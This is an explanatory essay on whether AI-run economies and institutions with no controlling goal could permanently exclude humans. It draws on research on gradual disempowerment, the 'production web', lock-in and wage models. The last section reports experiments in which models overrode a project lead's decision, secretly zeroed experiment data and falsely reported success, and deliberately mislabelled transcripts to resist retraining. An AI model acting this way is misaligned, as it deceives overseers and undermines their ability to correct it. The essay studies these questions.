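# Could AI economies and institutions with no controlling goal keep humans excluded permanently?

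## What does it mean for people to be shut out with no one in charge?

Research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly focused on disasters in which a powerful AI system with its own goal takes control from people and keeps it. A smaller body of work considers a future in which AI systems run markets, firms and public offices, and people have no real say over what happens even though no AI system commands the others. Whether people's exclusion could last indefinitely when nothing is trying to maintain it remains an open question.

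Suppose that, some decades from now, a town in a dry valley wants to replant its orchards and needs more water than the river authority allots it each year. AI systems do nearly all the work that affects the request. The authority's licensing system approves a larger allocation only if the applicant shows funding and spare canal capacity. The bank's lending system funds waterworks only for allocations the authority has already approved. The system that schedules the canals has sold their capacity years ahead. The system that buys water for the region's factories renews its contracts whenever the price stays under a ceiling. None of these systems is malfunctioning, and when the town council applies each spring, it receives an accurate list of the missing documents.

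Nobody in the town is in danger. The tap water is clean, food is cheap, and a payment arrives each month. But the council, which has a reason to change the allocation, has no authority to do so. The licensing office could change it, but the river authority rates the office on speed and legal consistency, and the present allocation does well on both, so the office has no reason to act. The bank could waive its rule and take a small loss, but the canals would still be full. A human commissioner signs the authority's decisions, but if she refuses, last year's allocation stays in force.

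People complained of something like this long before AI. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote of bureaucracy that "the rule of Nobody is not no-rule" and called it "a tyranny without a tyrant", in a passage reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Our Crisis of Disempowerment*. But her bureaucrats were human, and a human clerk might bend a rule out of frustration with it or because it hurts a relative.

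In his essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines algorithms gradually replacing the people in an economy. He starts with a company that makes car batteries. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer is a mother driving her child to soccer practice. These people are replaced one at a time, each for a sound business reason, until algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other algorithm-run companies. The smallest version has two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to get steel, and they trade with each other forever whether or not anyone wants either product.

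Alexander also raised the obvious objection. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of supply should end at a human customer and every chain of ownership at a human shareholder. A closed loop could form only by accident, although he allowed that small mismatches might add up over a hundred layers. He doubted that the world would get that far, since he expected superintelligence to emerge suddenly from a laboratory first. The objection seems sound as an argument that the economy would still serve people, but it is weaker as an argument that people would control it. The townspeople may well drink the water at the end of the canal and own the purchasing firm through their pension fund, but they cannot replant the orchards unless their shares carry votes that change what the firm does.

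### Exclusion is neither extinction nor collapse

*Exclusion* is a condition in which people cannot meaningfully command resources or change how society is run, even if they are alive and well fed. When one town loses a fight over water, that is ordinary politics, as long as the town can appeal the authority's decision to a court, a legislature or the country's voters. It becomes exclusion when, for every town, all of those routes lead back to the same systems or to others like them.

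*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) contains some of the best-known stories about AI with nobody in charge. In them, humanity dies out, although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". The townspeople, by contrast, may live long and comfortable lives.

The outcomes need separate names, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, supply three. *Human extinction* means that no living member of the species remains. *Irreversible civilisational collapse* means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. *Permanent human disempowerment* means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with every realistic means of restoring that influence, possibly amid material plenty. The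 three can overlap. To keep them apart, the two researchers describe the state of the world by three quantities,

(*S*<sub>bio</sub>, *C*<sub>civ</sub>, *H*<sub>agency</sub>),

which stand for biological survival, civilisational capacity and effective human agency. Agency runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), though they offer this as shorthand and not as a scale that anyone can yet measure. In the town's world survival and capacity are high, perhaps higher than today, and agency is close to zero.

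Low agency is not the same as *permanent* disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat separately. They define *Q*<sub>agency</sub> as the probability that people avoid permanently losing influence, given that some hazardous process, such as a gradual handover of decisions, is under way. *H* measures only people's current influence, so a low value of one does not establish a low value of the other. The town's sixty rejected applications show that it has had sixty bad years. To show that every later application must also fail, someone has to explain why each realistic way of regaining influence would remain unavailable. Delegation alone does not explain this, since people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the terms.

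Sienicki and Sienicki also do a piece of bookkeeping that brings out how easily this outcome drops from view. Let *E* be the event that humanity reaches any of the three endpoints, and *C* the event of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* and *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*).

Most pictures of AI disaster belong to the first term, but the town belongs entirely to the second because no catastrophe ever occurs there. Anyone who estimates the danger from catastrophes alone has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the second term is zero.

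### What counts as having a goal

Whether anything in the valley is *trying* to keep the town out depends on what a goal is. A *coherent goal* is an aim that stays the same over time and across situations and that a system's actions consistently serve.

The strictest version of goal-directedness is what decision theorists call utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes. No physical system fully manages this, because the calculation is intractable, so Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, proposes a spectrum. Her examples run from an ordinary thermostat, near one end, through a thermostat that also works the windows, to a system far along the spectrum that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Humans fall somewhere in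 between. Grace argues that a system can reliably push towards an outcome in familiar conditions without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a household robot made up entirely of a huge number of if-then reflexes. It tidies the house well, but it has no impetus to find strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more single-minded.

"No controlling goal" can therefore describe four rather different situations.

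The systems might have no goals at all. The licensing office, for example, would have none if it used a fixed formula to calculate allocations from rainfall and population.

The AI systems might have only local tasks. A purchasing system, for example, looks for cheap water. It compares suppliers and plans ahead, sometimes cleverly, but only to do that job, and its work is the same no matter who governs the town.

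Their goals might be unstable. Suppose the bank retrains its lending system every few months, and the system favours growth after one update and caution after the next, or ranks the same two loans differently depending on how the application describes them. Such a system might not become consistent over time, even if it tries to correct itself. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such repairs succeed more often than they fail.

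Finally, there might be many stable goals that conflict. One AI system works steadily for farm exports, another for the health of the river and a third for the factories, and the allocation is whatever compromise they reach. The valley as a whole still has no goal, but each system has a lasting one, which gives it a reason to defend its share, strike bargains and perhaps defeat the others.

A *goal-less order* is an economy and a set of institutions in which AI systems do local tasks and neither the whole nor any dominant part pursues a goal. Its opposite is an *AI ruler*, which is one AI system, or a group acting as one, that holds power and has a coherent goal. Local tasks and unstable goals are central to this subject because, where AI systems have them, there is the least that could be holding people down on purpose.

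An automated economy can tend towards growth without having growth as a goal, because nothing in it need choose actions for the sake of growth. The difference would show if the townspeople found a way round the rules, for instance by digging a reservoir that no regulation covers. A ruler whose goal required their exclusion would notice and close the gap. In an order with no such goal, the reservoir would meet resistance only if it interfered with somebody's narrow job. That may be good for the town, but it also means that if the order does last, it must be for some reason other than someone watching for gaps and closing them.

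Grace describes a world of narrow AI systems as comparatively hopeful. In her sketch, some systems direct traffic and others try to make Walmart profitable, but none has any drive to take over the universe, and the result "looks kind of like the current world". This is a good reply to an argument about AI systems that seize control to serve their goals. But it doesn't address the town's complaint, because even if no system had a motive to take the water, the council would still lack the authority to move it.

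### Control without a controller

Nobody is in charge of the world today either. There is no global government and no plan for humanity. So perhaps people have no control to lose, as some critics of the phrase "loss of control" have said.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conclusion by defining control as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a fair lottery, which no one can win reliably. The definition doesn't require a commander, but a person or group in control does need four things: the ability to set goals and later reset them; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way ("requisite variety", a term from cybernetics); and parts that work toward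 roughly the same ends.

Humanity meets these conditions loosely. As Chin and colleagues describe it, humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions, through culture, markets and the competition between ideas. It does have a collective capacity, stronger in some cases than in others, to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Their clearest example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover after the bans took effect. They also mention the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a weaker example because global emissions kept rising after it.

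Watson and Brezovec, social theorists whom the same paper discusses, would not grant even that much. They hold that an outsider can only perturb a political system, never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about framing, because a theorist who allows that people can observe a system and shape its conditions has already admitted most of what they mean by control. The reply is persuasive within limits, because without some such notion of control we could not distinguish a public that can get a chemical banned from one that cannot get an orchard watered.

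In the valley, sensing, deciding and intervening all still go on. Meters report the soil moisture, software picks a schedule, and pumps start. But the residents can no longer put a goal into that loop or take one out. No AI system needs to have gained the ability they lost. Chin and colleagues make the general point that disruption by AI can be enough for people to lose control, whether or not any AI acquires it. They add that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. A resident controls her kitchen tap, but she, the council and the national electorate may all have lost control of the river.

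*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes three ways people can be disempowered. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things. Under disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. The paper is about takeover, in which AI systems seize power, but the town suffers disenfranchisement and some incapacitation without any seizure. This happened through a long series of sensible delegations, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

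### How long is permanent?

A future that has become fixed is usually said to be *locked in*. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict, as if the observer had watched millions of civilisations like ours. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, which they use to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if this observer would be notably uncertain about it beforehand, but would afterwards assign real probability to a much smaller set of possibilities.

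They chose this over the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Ord's definition requires saying who would make the changes and what options they have, which is difficult once some of the actors are machines that people built to disfavour certain changes. Exclusion, however, does concern what a particular group, people, can do. Both notions are useful, and a situation can fit one without fitting the other.

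Lock-in applies to a feature of the world, so one feature can stay fixed while everything around it changes. Over two hundred years, the bank in the valley might fail, the river authority might merge with its neighbour, a rival might take over the canals, and the purchasing software might be replaced several times. Even the well-informed observer could not say who will be scheduling the pumps by then, but might be nearly certain that it will be nobody who answers to the town. People can therefore stay excluded for a very long time even if each arrangement that excludes them is short-lived.

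Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about a lock-in of values, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a narrow range and are unlikely ever to leave it. An order with no controlling goal fits that description poorly and fits another of their examples better. If many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, coordination among all of them could become permanently impossible, even though no one intended that.

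"Permanent" cannot sensibly mean "provably forever". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count values as globally locked in even if the lock-in eventually ends, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable humanity's future is. In one of their cases, it ends after a billion years, when civilisation meets aliens. They use such long timescales because life could last that long, and they think institutions built on AGI could too.

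For the townspeople, a shorter period would count as permanent. Exclusion that lasted three centuries would outlast everyone who remembered having a say, and everyone those people had taught. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that AI systems could think much faster than people, and that if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. Exclusion that lasted a century under those conditions would have survived many more changes of regime than a century used to bring.

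Both timescales matter, but while historians have records of institutions that lasted for centuries, claims about millions of years rest only on arguments. Anyone claiming permanence therefore needs to say how long they mean, as well as give the account of closed exits that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for.

Their outline of how permanent disempowerment could come about has three steps before the endpoint. Consequential authority passes to AI systems, then meaningful human agency wears away, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They insist that each step needs its own argument, which raises three questions about an order with no controlling goal. How does exclusion begin if nobody decides on it and no system seizes anything? What maintains it if nothing in the order aims to keep people out? And what could bring about *readmission*, in which people regain real influence after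 a period without any?

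## How could economies and institutions come to run without people?

The town in the valley had some power over the river authority before it filed the first of its sixty rejected applications. The authority employed local people to open the sluice gates and read the meters, and it relied on their taxes. If they stopped working or paying, the canals stopped running. No law gave the town this power, so the town lost it without anyone repealing a law when machines took over the gates, the meters and most of the work that people used to pay tax on.

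Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build a general argument from losses of this kind. They observe that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though imperfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But these systems have also always needed human labour and thought, and one that neglects people too badly eventually breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI removes the need for people, the steering weakens too, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves little. *Misalignment*, the gap between what an AI system or an institution does and what people want from it, can then grow until people are excluded.

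### What economies, states and cultures need people for

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. (The figures overlap because one measures income and the other spending.) Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that the modern economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because strangers, from farmers to baristas, work for pay, and because somebody pays her for her own work. If AI systems do the work instead, the money that paid her wages goes elsewhere, and she loses her say in what the economy produces unless somebody redistributes the money.

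Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that traces mass schooling and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated troops. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security service with people, who can refuse an order. *Rentier states*, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, are the closest existing example of governments that need their citizens less. Because these states tax people little, their citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. This comparison is probably the best evidence in their paper, but it covers only the dependence on taxes. Oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, and no one has yet observed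 a state that runs without them.

Culture has needed people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such ideologies in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get another company's model to play the character. But people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating.

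### Why people would hand over the work

Each step toward replacing people with AI can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that requires human approval for every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Training an accountant takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Human workers come with minimum wages, safety rules and social security payments, and AI systems carry few such costs. Even before AI can do a job, people avoid training for it if they expect it to vanish, and the resulting shortage of skills gives employers another reason to automate. Governments face a similar choice over their armies and economic planning, where falling behind a rival state may be dangerous.

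All of these are forms of *selection pressure*, the tendency of more competitive firms, states or practices to replace less competitive ones, whether or not anyone intends it. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions.

AI would probably replace human staff in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win on speed, but their output expresses different values from the work of people without assistants, the values expressed in important work can shift even while people still hold every job. Some companies may already organize work this way. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles,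 according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). Whether such a move adds to a person's influence depends on whether a supervisor's refusal has any effect, and in the valley, the commissioner's refusal has none.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but AI systems make a growing share of the economy's decisions, as happens to the townspeople. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains for human goods. In culture, relative disempowerment might resemble the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and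 a wider reach than before while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Relative disempowerment could go unnoticed for a long time because output and incomes would both be rising.

### Why one safeguard may not repair another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on a state that had less reason to serve them. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their work and cooperation, but that need weakens as AI companies supply more of its revenue. Paying citizens' incomes would also give the state power over them that it didn't have before.

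Other remedies have similar problems. To protect people from manipulative AI-made culture, a government needs the power to decide what culture is acceptable, and that power makes it harder for voters to hold the government to account. Giving voters more direct control over the state also gives more influence to whatever shapes their opinions. The economy, the state and culture can restrain one another, but they can also influence one another in harmful ways. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could use theirs to weaken the rules that keep people employed.

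This argument shows that redistribution can backfire, but not that it must. Retired people in many countries live largely on state payments, and politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need working people, and that nobody knows how governments would treat a population made up entirely of pensioners. That seems right, but it leaves open whether redistribution would backfire.

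### The production web

In March 2021, the researcher Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which includes a story that traces such pressures through a whole economy.

In Critch's story, companies adopt software to help managers, and it works so well that managers let it direct the staff. Companies without it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they form a *production web* that needs nothing from outside companies. One firm in the web develops software that does engineering and improves the management software. Most of the remaining employees leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court how consumers have suffered,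 and regulators cannot follow what the firms are doing. Even board members are unsure "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The story ends with the exhaustion of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but without its last few sentences it would describe exclusion.

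Critch then retells the story with changes. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Banks automate instead of dropping out, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance. In a fast version, automated organisations that broker deals by email dominate the economy by the start of the second year. The ending stays the same each time, and he uses this to introduce the *agent-agnostic process*, whose outcome is much the same whichever actors carry it out. He calls such a process *robust* if it also recovers from disturbances. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments under the name tkgilbert, explains that we can learn more about these processes from the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies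 or unions, than from the conduct of particular firms.

In the production web, a firm that slows down to consult people loses business to competitors that don't, so reforming a single company achieves little. Critch thinks changing the conditions for all companies may be easier, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of walking to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

Scott Alexander described an early version of the idea, an *ascended economy* in which algorithms run the firms. He also sketched how a firm that no human owns might arise. Someone writes a ride-hailing program that takes a small cut of each fare and uses it to pay anyone who lends it processing power. The government can arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

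Most firms have owners, however, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection to Critch's story on this basis in the discussion that followed. Suppose that a firm's AI systems are loyal to its shareholders. The firm would still automate fully, trade with other firms and invest as fast as they do. Christiano asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders. He argued that competition explains why firms produce a great deal, but not why their owners stop benefiting. He also asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't just tell the board where things were heading.

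Critch replied that the board would already have cancelled the meeting. At first, the automated chief executive checks in with the directors, who correct its course. But the check-ins slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. It might warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may prevent an agreement. On this account, the problem is more the lack of an agreement between companies than any one machine.

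Christiano objected that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, and the rest is about what it costs firms to look after people. Christiano believes it is so cheap that firms which do it would lose ground only very slowly. If everyone else saves 99% of their income and one investor saves 95%, he estimated, her share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.) Critch answered that small advantages add up, and that people who want to keep their influence will often copy or invest in whoever pursues production most ruthlessly. Christiano asked why the ruthless producers would have been ahead to begin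 with, and the two never settled the question. A later reviewer of the post added that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

Christiano's objection seems to weaken the end of Critch's story more than its middle. The boards give up control when they cancel the check-ins, and they could go on collecting dividends for a century afterwards. A similar limit applies to Carl Shulman's argument, in the same discussion, that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown and that loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. In the valley's world, the advisers could truthfully report that nobody was in danger.

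### What happens to wages

Economists have begun to work out what people would earn in a world where machines could do everything. In the model that Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, sets out, people or computers can do any kind of work, and the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power devoted to that work, and *α* is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical jobs, *Q* also includes the energy that machines use.

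Restrepo's model separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes enormously valuable. His examples include energy production and logistics, as well as policing and decision making, which matter for human influence. The economy can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, which might include hospitality, the arts and the work of judges. He proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it beside them. The number of people is limited, so an economy that left a bottleneck entirely to them would stop growing.

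When all work is bottleneck work, total output approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now all the computing power in the economy, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power yields. Each worker earns *A* times the computing power that her work saves. Labour's share of income is therefore *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Suppose that *H* is 100 units. With 900 units of computing power, workers receive 10% of all income. With 9,900 units they receive 1%, although their total pay hasn't changed. Supplementary work offers no escape, because if wages for it rose above the cost of automating it, firms would automate it.

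The share of the world's income that people earn could become extremely small. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain and 10<sup>54</sup> for all the computers that might one day exist. At those values, ten billion people would earn about one part in 10<sup>26</sup>.

Workers as a group would not be poor, though. Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient market their labour must be worth at least that much outside the zone. Individual workers may still lose heavily. If new algorithms set the pace of automation, a worker's pay drops at once when a machine takes over her last remaining task, whereas pay adjusts gradually if computing power is the scarce factor.

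The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the people in the zone also need land that AI companies want. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people own these resources and would collect the rent. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear is a case in which that expectation is wrong or people no longer own the property. Both Restrepo and Kulveit's group predict that labour's share of income will shrink, but only Kulveit's group gives reasons to expect hunger.

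A labour share near zero doesn't mean that people's share of income is near zero, because somebody owns the computers. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. It is doubtful that owning the machines would also preserve people's influence, but his model doesn't address this. In his model, threatening to stop working no longer gives people leverage. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers quit today, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

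### From onset to permanence

Restrepo's predictions, which Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) call striking in *Discussion*, apply to a world with both AGI and abundant computing power. Accounts of gradual disempowerment rest on a similar condition, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their shared assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters in Restrepo's model because, as long as even one bottleneck is not automated, the people who can do that work remain scarce and growth requires paying them. A small group of irreplaceable engineers might have more bargaining power than whole trade unions have today.

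It is also unclear whether the power people lose would go to a few others or to no one. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. If a few owners or officials kept control of the machines, most people would still be excluded, but by identifiable rulers with their own goals. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe are also compatible with this outcome. An order with no controlling goal would emerge only if the owners and officials handed over their decisions too, as Critch's boards do.

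If machines become cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, and governments and companies fail to agree on limits, there is a fairly strong case that people could lose most of their influence without anyone planning it.

The case that this loss of influence would be permanent is much thinner. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" and "global and permanent", but nearly all of their argument explains why human influence would shrink. Their main reason for thinking it would never recover is that the process may disable the usual means of correcting course. They also believe that people can still intervene now. However, they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment.

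Restrepo's result holds indefinitely, since labour's share of income keeps falling as long as computing power grows. But it concerns what people earn by working, and people without economic leverage may have other leverage, such as votes, property or the ability to revolt. Critch's process is also robust only in a limited sense. His walkers reach the restaurant even if one wanders off, but the whole group could still decide to eat somewhere else.

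## Do AI systems have stable goals today, alone or in groups?

The AI systems in the valley have only local tasks by assumption. Real systems that could run a bank or a river authority might be different, and researchers have begun to study how today's systems behave. Most of their experiments use *language models*, the systems behind chatbots, or *agents*, which are language models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some experiments test whether a model makes the same mistake twice, others test whether it keeps to a job under pressure, and a few put many agents into a team or a market. These experiments measure different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

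### Inconsistent mistakes

When an AI system does something that nobody wanted, it may be steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or it may just be muddled. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence*, in their sense, is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

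incoherence = variance / error.

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose that two AI systems forecast how much water the valley's river will carry, and the correct figure is 100 units. The first system forecasts 110 every time. Its bias is 10 and its variance is 0, so its error is 100 and its incoherence is 0. The second forecasts 98 half the time and 114 the other half. Its average forecast is 106, so its squared bias is 36, and each forecast is 8 units from that average, so its variance is 64. Its error is also 100, but 64 of that comes from variance, so its incoherence is 0.64. An engineer could eliminate the first system's error by subtracting 10 from every forecast, but subtracting 6 from each of the second system's forecasts would only reduce its error to 64.

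The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave. Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so for those exams the researchers applied the same split to the probabilities the model gave each option. On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were more scattered.

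The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging many answers to one question reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be repeated, such as a bank making a particular loan.

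Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI system that tries to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their research dates from the summer of 2025, so the models they studied are now well over a year old.

### What the measure leaves out

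Critics soon objected that "incoherence" is a misleading name, because it measures the share of a model's error that is scattered, not how often the model errs. A model that errs once in a million tries scores close to 1 if those rare errors are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. Deliberate variation, such as a good poker player's, would also count as scatter. The most important objection here is that the tasks all have known right answers, so they cannot reveal whether a system has any long-run aim, since a system hiding one could still do well on a science exam.

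Another critic accepted the numbers but doubted that they reveal anything about the models. On some questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Answers from long attempts would then vary more no matter who made the attempts, even when the researchers compare attempts at a single question. A third critic thought the measure combines failures with different causes, and predicted that most of the rise comes from agents losing track of their instructions during long tasks. Researchers could test that by repeating the instructions just before the agent decides.

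The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They admitted that they had written their online summary hastily, and revised it to make clear that the measure covers only the share of error that comes from variance. But they defended the central idea, arguing that a model that consistently worked toward an unwanted outcome would show up as bias, and that errors that differ between copies of a model and from day to day are less dangerous than errors that all push the same way. This seems right about a system that reveals its aim during the test, but it doesn't address one that behaves well until the test is over.

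The paper therefore supports a fairly modest claim about the valley. When models like these fail at long, hard tasks, their failures tend not to build toward any particular outcome. This claim doesn't cover what the models aim at when they succeed.

### Consistent preferences

A more direct way to look for aims is to make models choose between things. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better version of the one before it. They had models choose between every step of a ladder and 30 unrelated statements. A model that chooses a new canal over a new road should still choose the canal if it carries more water. A model passes a comparison only if it never picks a better version less often than a worse one.

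Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25% to 54% of these comparisons when they answered immediately, and 58% to 74% when they reasoned first. The largest model was not the most consistent. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but these models were clearly some way from having the single fixed measure of outcomes that decision theorists have in mind.

Other results suggest that models are more consistent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' answers to questions about risk have become much more stable as models have grown, perhaps because newer models calculate the expected value of each option when the question makes that easy. In the *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) experiment, models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Twenty models from ten providers had similar preferences, many of which their training objectives do not easily explain.

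### Motives that appear in the moment

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked at whether models from six companies would act against an employer, which goes much further than preferring one task over another. They placed the models as agents in fictional workplaces, where an automated auditor played their users and colleagues. They ran each of the main scenarios 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the outcomes.

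In one scenario, set in an AI laboratory, the agent has objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent to further training, and the project lead has overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with a file of zeros, reported a success, and admitted the change only after the lead asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid something once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, but each openly blocked or altered the experiment in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

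A second experiment gives better evidence about goals. Lynch and his colleagues asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that the correct one would help train such refusals out of future models. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would no longer have that effect.

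The transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, and only the consequences of the label changed. This resembles the test that the town's unregulated reservoir would provide, since a system with a goal should respond when something threatens the outcome it favours. But the motive was fairly easy to overcome. Once the researchers defined "non-compliant" more tightly, the same model labelled 92% of the transcripts correctly, even though the label still had the threatening consequence. When they let the Claude models decline to answer, most did, though some wrong labels remained.

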